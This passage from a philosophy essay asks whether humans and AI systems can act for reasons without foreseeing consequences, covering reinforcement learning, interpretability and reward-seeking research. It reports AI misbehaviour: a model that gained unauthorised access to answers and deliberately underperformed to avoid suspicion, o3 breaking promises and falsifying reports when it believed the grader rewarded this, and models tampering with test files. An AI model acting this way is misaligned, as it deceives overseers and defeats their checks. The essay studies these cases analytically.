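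But Owens also thinks that a habitual action is intentional only if a value judgement controls it. Sarah would not let her habit determine what she does if she came to think that truthfulness was worthless. The robot with two numbers cannot make such a judgement about its tendency to go left.

According to Owens, then, Sarah acts intentionally and freely but not on a reason, because a reason would have to recommend this particular answer and she sees nothing to recommend it. A critic of the necessity claim could object that "I'm no liar" suggests she refuses to give the other answer because it would be a lie, which is an act feature. Owens would reply that the thought stops her from deliberating and isn't something she weighs in favour of telling the truth. This seems too narrow a view of reasons. People often act on a consideration without weighing it against anything, and if Sarah would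 have said something flattering had it been true, its being false surely helps explain why she didn't. On that reading, she acts for a reason that doesn't include any expected result.

In *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (2019), Kalis and Ometto argue that many habitual actions are done for reasons. In one example, a woman goes for a run at nine every morning. When the clock shows nine, she reaches for her running shoes without thinking, and she may do so even if she injured her knee the day before. Some philosophers, including Railton, would say that she acts for a reason because an unconscious mental state of the right kind causes her movement. Kalis and Ometto object that these philosophers also have to exclude cases like Davidson's climber. The usual way to exclude them is to require that the agent be conscious of her reason or reason from it, but habitual action is supposed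 to involve neither.

Kalis and Ometto's own account begins with Anscombe's question "Why?" Someone taking an onion from a cupboard can answer that she is chopping onions to make risotto for Christmas dinner. She knows this while she acts, and need not have thought it through beforehand. Similarly, the runner can say that she is getting her shoes in order to go running. They think that such knowledge is enough for her to be acting for a reason.

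Kalis and Ometto allow that some habits fail the test. In one often repeated story, Soviet soldiers on a secret mission landed in Cuba and unthinkingly marched off in perfect formation. If the soldiers did not know they were marching in formation, they did not do it for a reason. Kalis and Ometto also point out that their argument works only if Anscombe's approach to action is right.

The runner with the injured knee is a difficult case. A follower of Davidson will ask whether her answer is true, since the clock made her reach for the shoes and she did so even though she couldn't run. Kalis and Ometto can reply that she had forgotten about her knee. She is surprised to remember that she can't use the shoes, but not to find herself reaching for them. This is a fair reply if she stops as soon as she remembers. If she puts on the shoes anyway, laces them and then sits down, it is hard to believe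 that she did it in order to run.

Their account only partly supports critics of the necessity claim. The runner's reason is still a result, the run, and she knows about it as she acts. But if the clock rather than the thought of running selected her movement, she acted for a reason without anticipating its consequences, and the single-action version of the claim is false. This would not refute the capacity version, because on any morning she could stop and work out what running would do to her knee.

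### Intent without a model

Unlike a runner or a rat, an artificial system can have stored values without being able to look ahead. Computer scientists call such systems "model-free". In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that these systems can still have intentions. "System 1" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast and effortless thinking.

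Ashton and Franklin use a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent wants what its training directly rewards. During training, it became more likely to choose an action because the action tended to lead to the rewarded result. It now chooses the action for that reason, and we might describe what it learned as a belief.

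Ashton and Franklin wonder whether this stretches "belief" too far. They admit that a model-free agent can't predict what its action will change or explain why it acted, and that getting it to obey a rule such as "do not lie" would be hard. So they also consider Duff's second test, on which an agent intends an effect if the agent would consider the action a failure without it. A system that stores expected rewards can register something like disappointment when it gets less than the stored value.

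The robot in the corridor shows the limits of this test. When it goes left and gets nothing, its error is 0 − 8 = −8, so it registers a failure. But if someone replaced the charger in room A with a machine that swapped the robot's battery for a full one, and this was also worth 10, the robot would register no failure. So at most it intends to get reward, not to reach a charger. Once training ends and its values are no longer updated, it might not register even a missing reward.

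Ashton and Franklin conclude that model-free agents may count as intentional only when we consider them together with the environment in which they learned. Butterfill reaches a similar conclusion about animals in the notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*. The connection between a situation and a response became strong because the response had rewarding outcomes in the past, and animals have such connections because the connections help bring about outcomes of that kind again. Butterfill infers that a habitual action is still directed at the outcome, even though it doesn't depend on what the animal now wants or believes.

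This seems right about what the action is for, but less convincing about what the agent intends, let alone its reason. The rat that leaves its food in the tray pressed the lever because pressing used to bring food it liked. That history explains the press, but the rat doesn't take anything about the food now as a reason to press.

### What a stored value predicts

A defender of the necessity claim might answer that stored values are predictions too. The number 8 is an estimate of how much reward will follow if the robot goes left. Daw and colleagues write that both systems depend on "predicted action values" and differ only in how they estimate them. If having such a value counts as anticipation, the model-free robot anticipates every time it chooses a door, as does a rat acting from habit.

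However, the number is a prediction only in a thin sense, because it contains no information about what will happen. A score of 8 could stand for a four-in-five chance of 10, a certain 8 or a one-in-ten chance of 80. The reward could come from a charger, a new battery or a programmer who rewards left turns. A prediction in the thick sense represents a particular result, such as being in room A. The agent can combine it with other knowledge about that result, for instance that the charger in room A is broken.

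The definition of anticipation does not quite settle which sense the necessity claim needs. It requires the agent to represent a result, and a defender could count 8 units of reward as a result. But then most of the arguments for the necessity claim would no longer support it. The argument from control was strongest for circumstances the agent has never met, where stored values are no help, and a single number is not the kind of counterfactual model that Davoody Beni's definition of agency requires. Only the argument from learning by error works equally well for thin predictions.

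The thin sense also includes too much. Suppose the machine at the information desk learns from a reward of 4 for every answer that matches the stock record. Its stored value for saying "no" would be a prediction of reward, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A defender who counts this as anticipating consequences no longer disagrees with someone who says that the machine chooses its answers because they are correct.

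Even in the thin sense, the claim might be false. Daw and colleagues describe systems that learn values and use them to train a separate policy, which alone determines what the system does in each situation. If an engineer deleted the stored values after training, the robot would still go left, but nothing in it would estimate how much reward that would bring.

The necessity claim therefore needs the thick sense of anticipation, and in that sense a purely model-free agent does not anticipate. Such an agent would refute the capacity version if it acted for reasons. The robot with two numbers is a poor candidate for acting for reasons, since it is hard to name any fact that it takes to favour going left. But a stored value can depend on much more than which door it is for. A system could learn to give handing over an umbrella a high score when its input shows that the umbrella was lent, and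 a low score when the input shows that it was a gift or that the owner has said "keep it". Its scores would then vary with the same facts that make a difference to Pim.

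## What trained AI systems foresee, and whether they act for reward

An engineer who builds a robot with one stored number for each door knows that it foresees nothing. It is harder to tell what a large neural network foresees, because training sets its internal connections and nobody writes down what they represent. "Model-free" means only that the engineers gave a system no explicit model of its environment, so the system may still have learned to look ahead. We need to know whether it did before using it as an example of acting without anticipation. Whether it acts to get reward is a separate question, since a system could foresee a great deal without acting to get reward.

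### A world model in the agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. They make no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how anyone trained it, but they do make these:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.
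- The agent receives goals, which can be sequences ("reach this state, then that one") or alternatives ("complete this sequence or that one"). The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
- The agent does not choose at random. Given the same goal and the same history, it always does the same thing.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ (delta) is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one succeeds at least 72% of the time.

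The proof shows how to extract the agent's knowledge from its choices alone. Suppose we can give the robot in the corridor any goal but can't look inside it. We tell it to go through the left door 50 times and to attempt one of two results, reaching room A at most k times or reaching it more than k times. Its first move must show which one it has chosen. The left door leads to room A four times out of five, so a robot that chooses perfectly will attempt "more than k" when k is 39 or less and "at most k" when k is 40 or more. The switch at 40 out of 50 gives us the probability of 0.8. We could learn what odds a gambler believes in much the same way, by offering her bets.

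A less than perfect robot might switch in the wrong place, so the estimate has a margin of error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. For the left door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.08 if the robot can handle goals of depth 51, and about 0.03 if it can handle depth 501. At depth 2 the error can be as large as 0.6, so the estimate gives almost no information. An agent can also manage with little knowledge of very unlikely events, because the error can be large compared with a small probability.

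Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that had learned from random exploration of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and closer for agents that could handle deeper goals. A 2026 extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, covers agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate.

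This result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem. The robot that followed the coloured lamps was a good regulator, but its two rules don't show where the doors lead, whereas the choices of the agents that Richens and colleagues describe would.

The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next move even though no one could learn the probabilities from its choices. If only the left door leads to room A, going left is the best way to get there whether it works four times in five or once in five. The theorem also does not cover agents with a narrow range of goals. Pim returns what it borrowed and does little else, so the theorem gives no reason to think Pim must have a model of the world.

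Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the agent's policy, the rule that takes it from situations and goals to actions, encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could instead consult an enormous table that lists the best move for every goal and history. We could recover the probabilities of each action's outcomes from the table, but the agent would choose its moves without representing their consequences. Anticipation requires such a representation, so the theorem alone can't establish that an agent anticipates. It still strengthens the argument from control, because it shows that wide competence at long tasks requires information about what actions lead to, and few real systems could store that information as a table of moves.

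### Planning in a network without an explicit model

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it uses predictions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million moves, without an explicit model of the game.

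The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the player's future moves from the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one kind of probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had worked out this information itself.

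Together, the readings for all the squares looked like a plan. In the examples Bush and colleagues describe, the plan grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a short route with a longer one when the short one was blocked. When the researchers kept the player still for five moves, giving the network more time to compute, the readings predicted the player's later actions more accurately.

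The readings could still have been a by-product that had no influence on the player's moves, so the researchers tested whether changing the network's internal activity changed its behavior. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which the player could push a box to its target by a short or long route. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers then edited its activity to represent never using the short route and setting off on the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

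| Where they made the edit | Player's path: plan edit | Player's path: random edit | Box's route: plan edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the boxes matter most here because a box's movement is something the player's actions cause, and therefore a narrow outcome, while the player's future steps are its own actions. The network represents the box's movement before it acts, and changing that representation usually changes what the network does. That is very close to anticipation as defined earlier. The evidence that the network also evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether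 networks in general learn to plan.

Anyone looking for a counterexample to the capacity version therefore can't simply choose a system that engineers call model-free.

### Preparing a rhyme and predicting a reader

Language models write one word, or part of a word, at a time, but they can look further ahead than the next one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence of this when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit", which it then used to end the line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

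So the model had selected its last word in advance and chosen the earlier words to fit. But "rabbit" was something the model was going to write, and the experiment gives no evidence that it represented anyone reading the poem. The model was preparing its later output, much as a woman writing a letter refers ahead to the finished letter. A defender of the necessity claim could call the completed rhyme a result of the earlier words, but that result consists of the model's own actions, so it is closer to a wide outcome than a narrow one.

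More recent models seem to predict how others will respond. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic report about a version of Claude Mythos that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone becoming suspicious is a narrow outcome, and if this thought guided what the model did, the model anticipated it. In another transcript, a version of OpenAI's o3 works out that some tests will fail and that the grading program would therefore mark it down.

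Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't closely match what it then does, and they chose their transcripts as illustrations. Still, the transcripts make it hard to deny that some current language models can foresee the effects of their actions. So, like Ruth, these models could at most be counterexamples to the single-action version of the necessity claim.

### What reward causes and what a system aims at

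The Sokoban network learned from reward, but the probes found representations of boxes and routes in it. Reward can shape a system that doesn't represent reward, as praise may have shaped Ruth's habit of returning things.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is:

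change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

In biology, z is a trait, w is reproductive success and w̄ is average success. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how strongly the trait goes together with success. In training, reward takes the place of success. Suppose that half of a model's answers are polite and that the grader checks only whether answers are correct. Polite answers happen to be correct 60% of the time and the others 40% of the time, so the covariance is 0.05 and the average score is 0.5. If training makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its score, the polite share rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 in one round, from 50% to 60%.

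Politeness has spread because of reward, although nobody rewarded politeness itself and the model need not represent any connection between the two. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". When they trained language models, the equation closely predicted how the measured traits changed.

A system can also learn to aim at the wrong thing. In one well-known case, a game-playing system received reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. The organisation uses "motivation" for anything that helps predict a system's choices. One of its examples is the motivation that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one, which is an act feature. Training could instil this motivation because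 graders reject code with missing brackets, but the system might add the bracket without representing a grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Other systems may represent their grader, the automated process that scores their output, and try to get high scores from it. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts to help its users and a model that acts to get a high score will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helping users.

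The researchers set up a conflict between what the grader likes and what users like. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that favoured one style of Python code and users who favoured another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The documents described only what each party liked, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader likes, the grader's preferences influence it more than the users' do.

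The reversal is essential because, in early trials, documents about a single party changed the models' behaviour in misleading ways. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test and choose what the tester seems to want.

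To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most comparisons the method identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think that the training worked least well on this model and that it already favoured the grader beforehand.

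They then studied four stages of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew from stage to stage compared with that of users, leadership or European law. The influence of those three relative to one another changed little, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone. The trend was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

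A further experiment concerned promises. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could complete its task only by using it. This table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
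| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the late version, the odds of breaking the promise were about 6.7 to 1 with the first pair of beliefs and about 1 to 10 with the second, a 68-fold difference. In the early version, the odds differed only about twofold. A second experiment, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, had a similar result.

The late version resembles the woman who repays Tom only because she plans to ask him for a bigger loan. It made the same promise under both pairs of beliefs but usually kept it under one pair and usually broke it under the other, so the promise can't explain the difference. Loyalty to the company's leadership can't explain it either, because that would have produced the opposite pattern.

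Training that rewards cheating seems to make models more likely to act on their beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by tampering with the test files. In one, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its choice of coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

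The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one family of models, and the tasks were mostly short. The invented documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. The models may really differ, but Højmark and colleagues had already cautioned that when the method finds nothing in a new model, the documents may have failed to change that model's beliefs about graders.

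A model's tendency to act for reward can also depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but, like the ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do what it had refused to do.

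A model's beliefs about its grader can make a large difference to its behaviour without the model expecting a reward and acting to get it. A pupil might write the date as her teacher likes it because she wants a better mark. Or she might treat the teacher's preference as the rule for writing dates in that class, and follow it even in an exercise she will never hand in. She would then be acting on an act feature, namely that this is what the teacher asked for. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use covers both pupils. It also covers a model that pleases its grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that seeking reward is only one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally well.

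### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If grader-pleasing does grow during training, the variety of that training may help explain why. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI organisations introduce a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis based on a toy model, in which reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

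In a simple illustration, each kind of task has its own rule that works only on that kind of task and starts with a weight of 100. The rule "do whatever the grader rewards" works on every task but starts with a weight of 1. Each round of training doubles the weight of every rule that would have succeeded in that round.

| Ten rounds of training | Weight of each special rule | Weight of pleasing the grader |
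|---|---|---|
| All on one kind of task | 102,400 | 1,024 |
| One round on each of ten kinds | 200 | 1,024 |

With one kind of task, the special rule remains stronger than pleasing the grader. But when there are ten kinds, each special rule can grow in only one round, and pleasing the grader becomes stronger than any of them.

"Do what the user asked" is another general strategy that might work in all ten kinds of task. If it too started at 100, it would finish at 102,400, so variety by itself doesn't favour reward-seeking over this strategy. But flawed graders do favour reward-seeking. If seven of the ten graders rewarded cheating instead, doing what the user asked would succeed only three times and finish at 800, behind pleasing the grader at 1,024. So varied training could also teach a system to value honesty or helpfulness for its own sake, as long as the graders reliably reward it.

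### Sripada's argument about responsibility

In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that no agent built on reinforcement learning can be truly morally responsible for what it does. The argument starts with the reward function, which specifies how much reward each state or action brings. A designer or biology has to set this function in advance, and Sripada thinks it determines what the agent seeks for its own sake.

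An agent that gets a reward of 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes will go for the cheese if it knows where both are and makes no mistakes. It might end up with the grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about where the cheese is, but Sripada argues that it cannot "knowingly and competently" choose them. Learning won't help, because learning improves the agent's estimates of how to get reward, and the reward function determines whether an estimate has improved. The same holds if the agent is rewarded for something bad and gets nothing for something good. It can't knowingly and competently do good, and it can't learn a better reward function, so Sripada concludes that we shouldn't blame it.

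Older arguments against responsibility assume either that the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything people do or, like the philosopher Galen Strawson's, that people are responsible for acting on their desires only if they are responsible for having them. Sripada's argument is meant to work without either assumption. It also applies to human beings if they are reinforcement learners, which Sripada finds plausible but regards as an open empirical question.

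Sripada considers several ways of rescuing the agent:

- Putting it in a more complicated world gives it more to learn but leaves the reward function alone, and making some of its choices random only makes it less predictable.
- A higher-level reward function could choose between lower-level ones. Someone would still have to fix the higher-level one in advance.
- The agent might get its reward for doing whatever morality requires. It could then give up deceiving people once it saw that it couldn't will everyone to do so. But another agent might get its reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and the same insight would leave it unmoved.
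- With enough evidence, people can correct almost any belief they start with, so perhaps an agent can correct its aims. Sripada replies that a reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

Such an agent could still act for reasons. If the cheese is on the left, that can be the agent's reason for going left, and it would go right if the cheese were on the right. Sripada asks for the further ability to act well when one's reward function favours acting badly.

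An agent that acts on features of acts that reward taught it to value is sometimes no different from one that acts to get cheese. The machine at the information desk is rewarded for matching the stock record, which is a feature of the act itself. If it keeps maximising that reward, it can't knowingly and competently give a false answer, however much good the answer might do.

Suppose instead that the machine has come to value accurate answers themselves, and the shop's owner changes the grader so that flattering answers earn more. The machine learns of the change and keeps giving accurate answers. By Sripada's definition, it is no longer acting both knowingly and competently, because it is passing up a larger reward. But it knows all the relevant facts, and it has made no mistake by the standard it uses. Its choice is incompetent only if it aims at reward, and whether a trained system does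 so is an empirical question. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 often behaved as if it aimed at reward, and the early version did so much less often.

If training continues, the new grader will probably turn the machine into a flatterer, as Sripada could point out. But that is a prediction about what the machine will become, and it doesn't show what the machine acts for now. Similarly, if Ruth moved to a town where people mocked anyone who paid their debts, she might eventually stop paying hers, but it wouldn't follow that she had been paying them all along to avoid mockery.

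Sripada's own account of "reward attachment" suggests a better reply. A boy who enjoys sport and his father's company becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and the team becomes a source of reward signals in his head. Accuracy may have become a source of reward for the machine in the same way, in which case it would be maximising its reward after all, whatever the shop's grader does. But in this sense, reward comes from whatever the agent has learned to value, so we should expect an agent with full knowledge and no lapses to act on what it values most. The same is true of Anscombe's just person, who would never knowingly convict an innocent defendant, and few people would deny her credit for refusing for that reason.

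Sripada could still object that the machine didn't choose which features of its answers training would teach it to value, but Ruth didn't choose her upbringing either. To conclude that neither is responsible, we would have to assume, as Strawson does, that agents are responsible for acting on their values only if they are responsible for having them. Sripada's argument was supposed to work without that assumption.

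## Attributing reasons to artificial agents

Two people can agree about everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it acts for reasons. Defining an agent's purposes precisely enough for an observer to test for them could help settle the disagreement.

### A formal definition of intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the intention with which an agent acts and connect it with the agent's reasons for its choice. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent as the one it chose, were that other action certain to cause the same outcome.

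In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth 2,000 pounds to him and the insurer will pay 10,000.

| What happens | Value to Bob |
|---|---|
| He starts the fire | 10,000 − 2,000 = 8,000 |
| He doesn't start it | 0 |
| He doesn't start it, but the insurer pays anyway | 10,000 |
| He doesn't start it, but something else destroys Alice's car | 0 |

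Bob would do better to leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still do better to start the fire if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he foresees both.

In simplified notation, the test is:

E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π′, with Y as under π)

Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative policy, U is utility and E is expected value. Y is a set of outcomes, which the right-hand side fixes at the values they would have had under π. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if the inequality holds and no smaller set would make it hold.

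The last condition covers people with more than one purpose. Earlier, we tested Ruth's reasons by removing them one at a time, which can mislead if either of two reasons would be enough. Suppose another woman repays 20 pounds because she hopes for a bigger loan and an introduction to Tom's employer, each worth 30 pounds to her. Paying is worth 60 − 20 = 40. If she were certain to get one of the benefits even without paying, keeping the money would be worth 30, so she would still pay. If she were certain to get both, keeping it would be worth 60, so she wouldn't. The smallest set of guaranteed benefits that would change her decision therefore contains both, and she intends both.

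An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He doesn't intend this death, because he believes the pedestrian is someone else. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision affects.

### Testing GPT-4

Observers rarely know what an AI system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition. They guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the system then acts differently. If it does, they take this as evidence that it intended the outcome. The two versions agree if the system always does what is best by its own standard, however the researchers alter its environment, and prefers its original choice to the alternative only when the original is strictly better.

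The first test case is the game-playing system that received reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. A system trained with coins in many places did change course.

They then tried GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023:

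- A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended the user to get medical attention.
- With instructions to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple.
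- In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 worked towards "monkey" first and then moved on, so it also seemed to intend a means to its goal.

A fourth result shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the test implies that it had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised the instructions all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm because of the added sentence. In both cases, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive.

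The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat passes it, because it stops heating if the room is certain to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that we can better model as rational agents.

### Can the definition register an act feature?

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. The insurance money lies on such a path, because Bob's decision causes the payment and the payment benefits him. But the machine at the information desk gets its 4 points directly for the match between its answer and the stock record, not for anything the answer causes. Even if the customer were certain to leave happy or return tomorrow, a false answer would still score 0.

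The formal definition also applies to the answer itself and to the utility it yields, since both are variables in the model. So by this definition, the machine intends to give the answer it gives. But any agent that prefers its choice to some alternative intends that choice in this sense, which doesn't show what the machine chose the answer for.

Redescribing the machine's reason could mean adding a variable, between the answer and the score, for having answered correctly. The machine would then intend accuracy, but applying the test to that intention is odd because nobody could guarantee that a false answer will be accurate, whereas an insurer could pay Bob without a fire. If umbrellas were delivered, "yes" would become accurate, but it would no longer be a false answer. The formula can still assign a score to a false but accurate answer, although no experimenter could produce one.

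The definition therefore works well for narrow outcomes, but it can capture a feature of an act only if the modeller adds a variable for it. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which someone acts from acting intentionally, and they don't claim to cover every kind of reason, so this isn't an objection to them. But a system may still have a reason for what it does even if the test finds no further outcome that it intends.

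### An assistant that won't say yes

Ben has left hospital and is learning to walk longer distances again. An AI assistant keeps his exercise record, with figures copied from his wristband. He walked 1,500 metres last week and 1,200 this week. When he asks whether he walked further this week, the assistant may answer only "yes" or "no". His physiotherapist has told the assistant that hearing "yes" would do him good, but it says "no".

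Three different assistants could give this answer.

The *forecaster* compares expected results. It values the encouragement at 5, but it estimates a 60% chance that Ben will check his wristband and stop trusting it, which it values at −10. "Yes" scores 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −1, and "no" scores 0.

The *honest assistant* compares each answer with all its evidence about the walks and rejects any answer it takes to be false, without using a forecast.

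The *habitual assistant* learned in training to compare the two totals in the record and report which is larger. It does this whenever someone asks such a question, without using anything else it knows.

Now suppose Ben loses his wristband, so the chance that he will discover a lie falls to 10%. "Yes" is still false, but the forecaster now gives it 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4 and says "yes". The other two assistants still say "no".

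To test the reverse, we give Ben his wristband back. The physiotherapist adds a note that on Thursday he also walked 600 metres on a treadmill without wearing it. His real total is 1,800 metres, so "yes" is now true. But Ben goes by his wristband and would be just as likely to lose trust in the assistant as he was at first, so the expected results of each answer are the same as at the start. The honest assistant changes its answer to "yes". The forecaster still says "no", although this is now false. The habitual assistant also still says "no", because the totals in the record haven't changed.

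| Assistant | At the start | Forecast changes, truth doesn't | Truth changes, forecast doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | No | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | No | Yes |
| Habitual | No | No | No |

The three designs are deliberately simple, and a real language model might combine them. Even if we knew exactly which design a model had, the accounts of acting for a reason would imply different answers about whether it does so.

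| Account | Forecaster | Honest assistant | Habitual assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-action version of the necessity claim | Meets the requirement | Does not act for a reason | Does not act for a reason |
| Butlin's sufficiency claim | Acts for a reason, if it learned its goals in the right way | Left open | Left open |
| Mantel's competence account | Can act for good reasons about results | Acts for a reason, if its records are beliefs | Doubtful, since it ignores the correction |
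| Korsgaard's account | Only if it endorses its motive | Only if it endorses its motive | Only if it endorses its motive |

Dung would add that each assistant needs beliefs. The honest assistant matters most to the necessity claim because its answer changes when only the truth changes, and stays the same when only the forecast changes. Anyone who still denies that it has a reason for its answer can't base that denial on its behavior in these cases.

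### What the test leaves open

If developers trained the habitual assistant on thousands of records with notes about missing walks, it might learn to add the 600 metres and would then give the same answers as the honest assistant. An unfamiliar correction, such as a note that last week's figure was in feet, might distinguish them again. But as training covers more kinds of correction, it becomes less clear what would make the result a mere habit rather than a grasp of whether the answer is true.

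The honest assistant might also be forecasting something we didn't vary, such as a grader penalising false answers. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, beliefs about the grader strongly affected whether a model kept its promise. We would therefore have to vary the assistant's beliefs about its grader as well as about Ben, and make sure it didn't treat the change as a hint about what the testers wanted.

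The assistant might instead forecast the results and then add 6 points to whichever answer is true, much as the bicycle seller weighs her honesty against a better price. At the start, "yes" would score −1 and "no" would score 6. When Ben lost his wristband, "yes" would score 4 and "no" 6, and after the treadmill note, "yes" would score 5 and "no" 0. This assistant would give the same answers as the honest one in all three situations. Raising the stakes could again distinguish the two assistants, but this one would still be acting partly on an act feature.

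Examining the assistant's internal workings could resolve some of these uncertainties, but it could not settle whether acting for a reason requires endorsing one's motive, since that is not a fact about the assistant.

### Stated reasons

If Ben asks each assistant why it said "no" at the start, all three might answer, "Because you walked less this week." This would be accurate for the honest assistant. The forecaster would be leaving out its calculation about his trust. The habitual assistant would be citing the fact that triggered its answer, but we wanted to know whether that fact was its reason.

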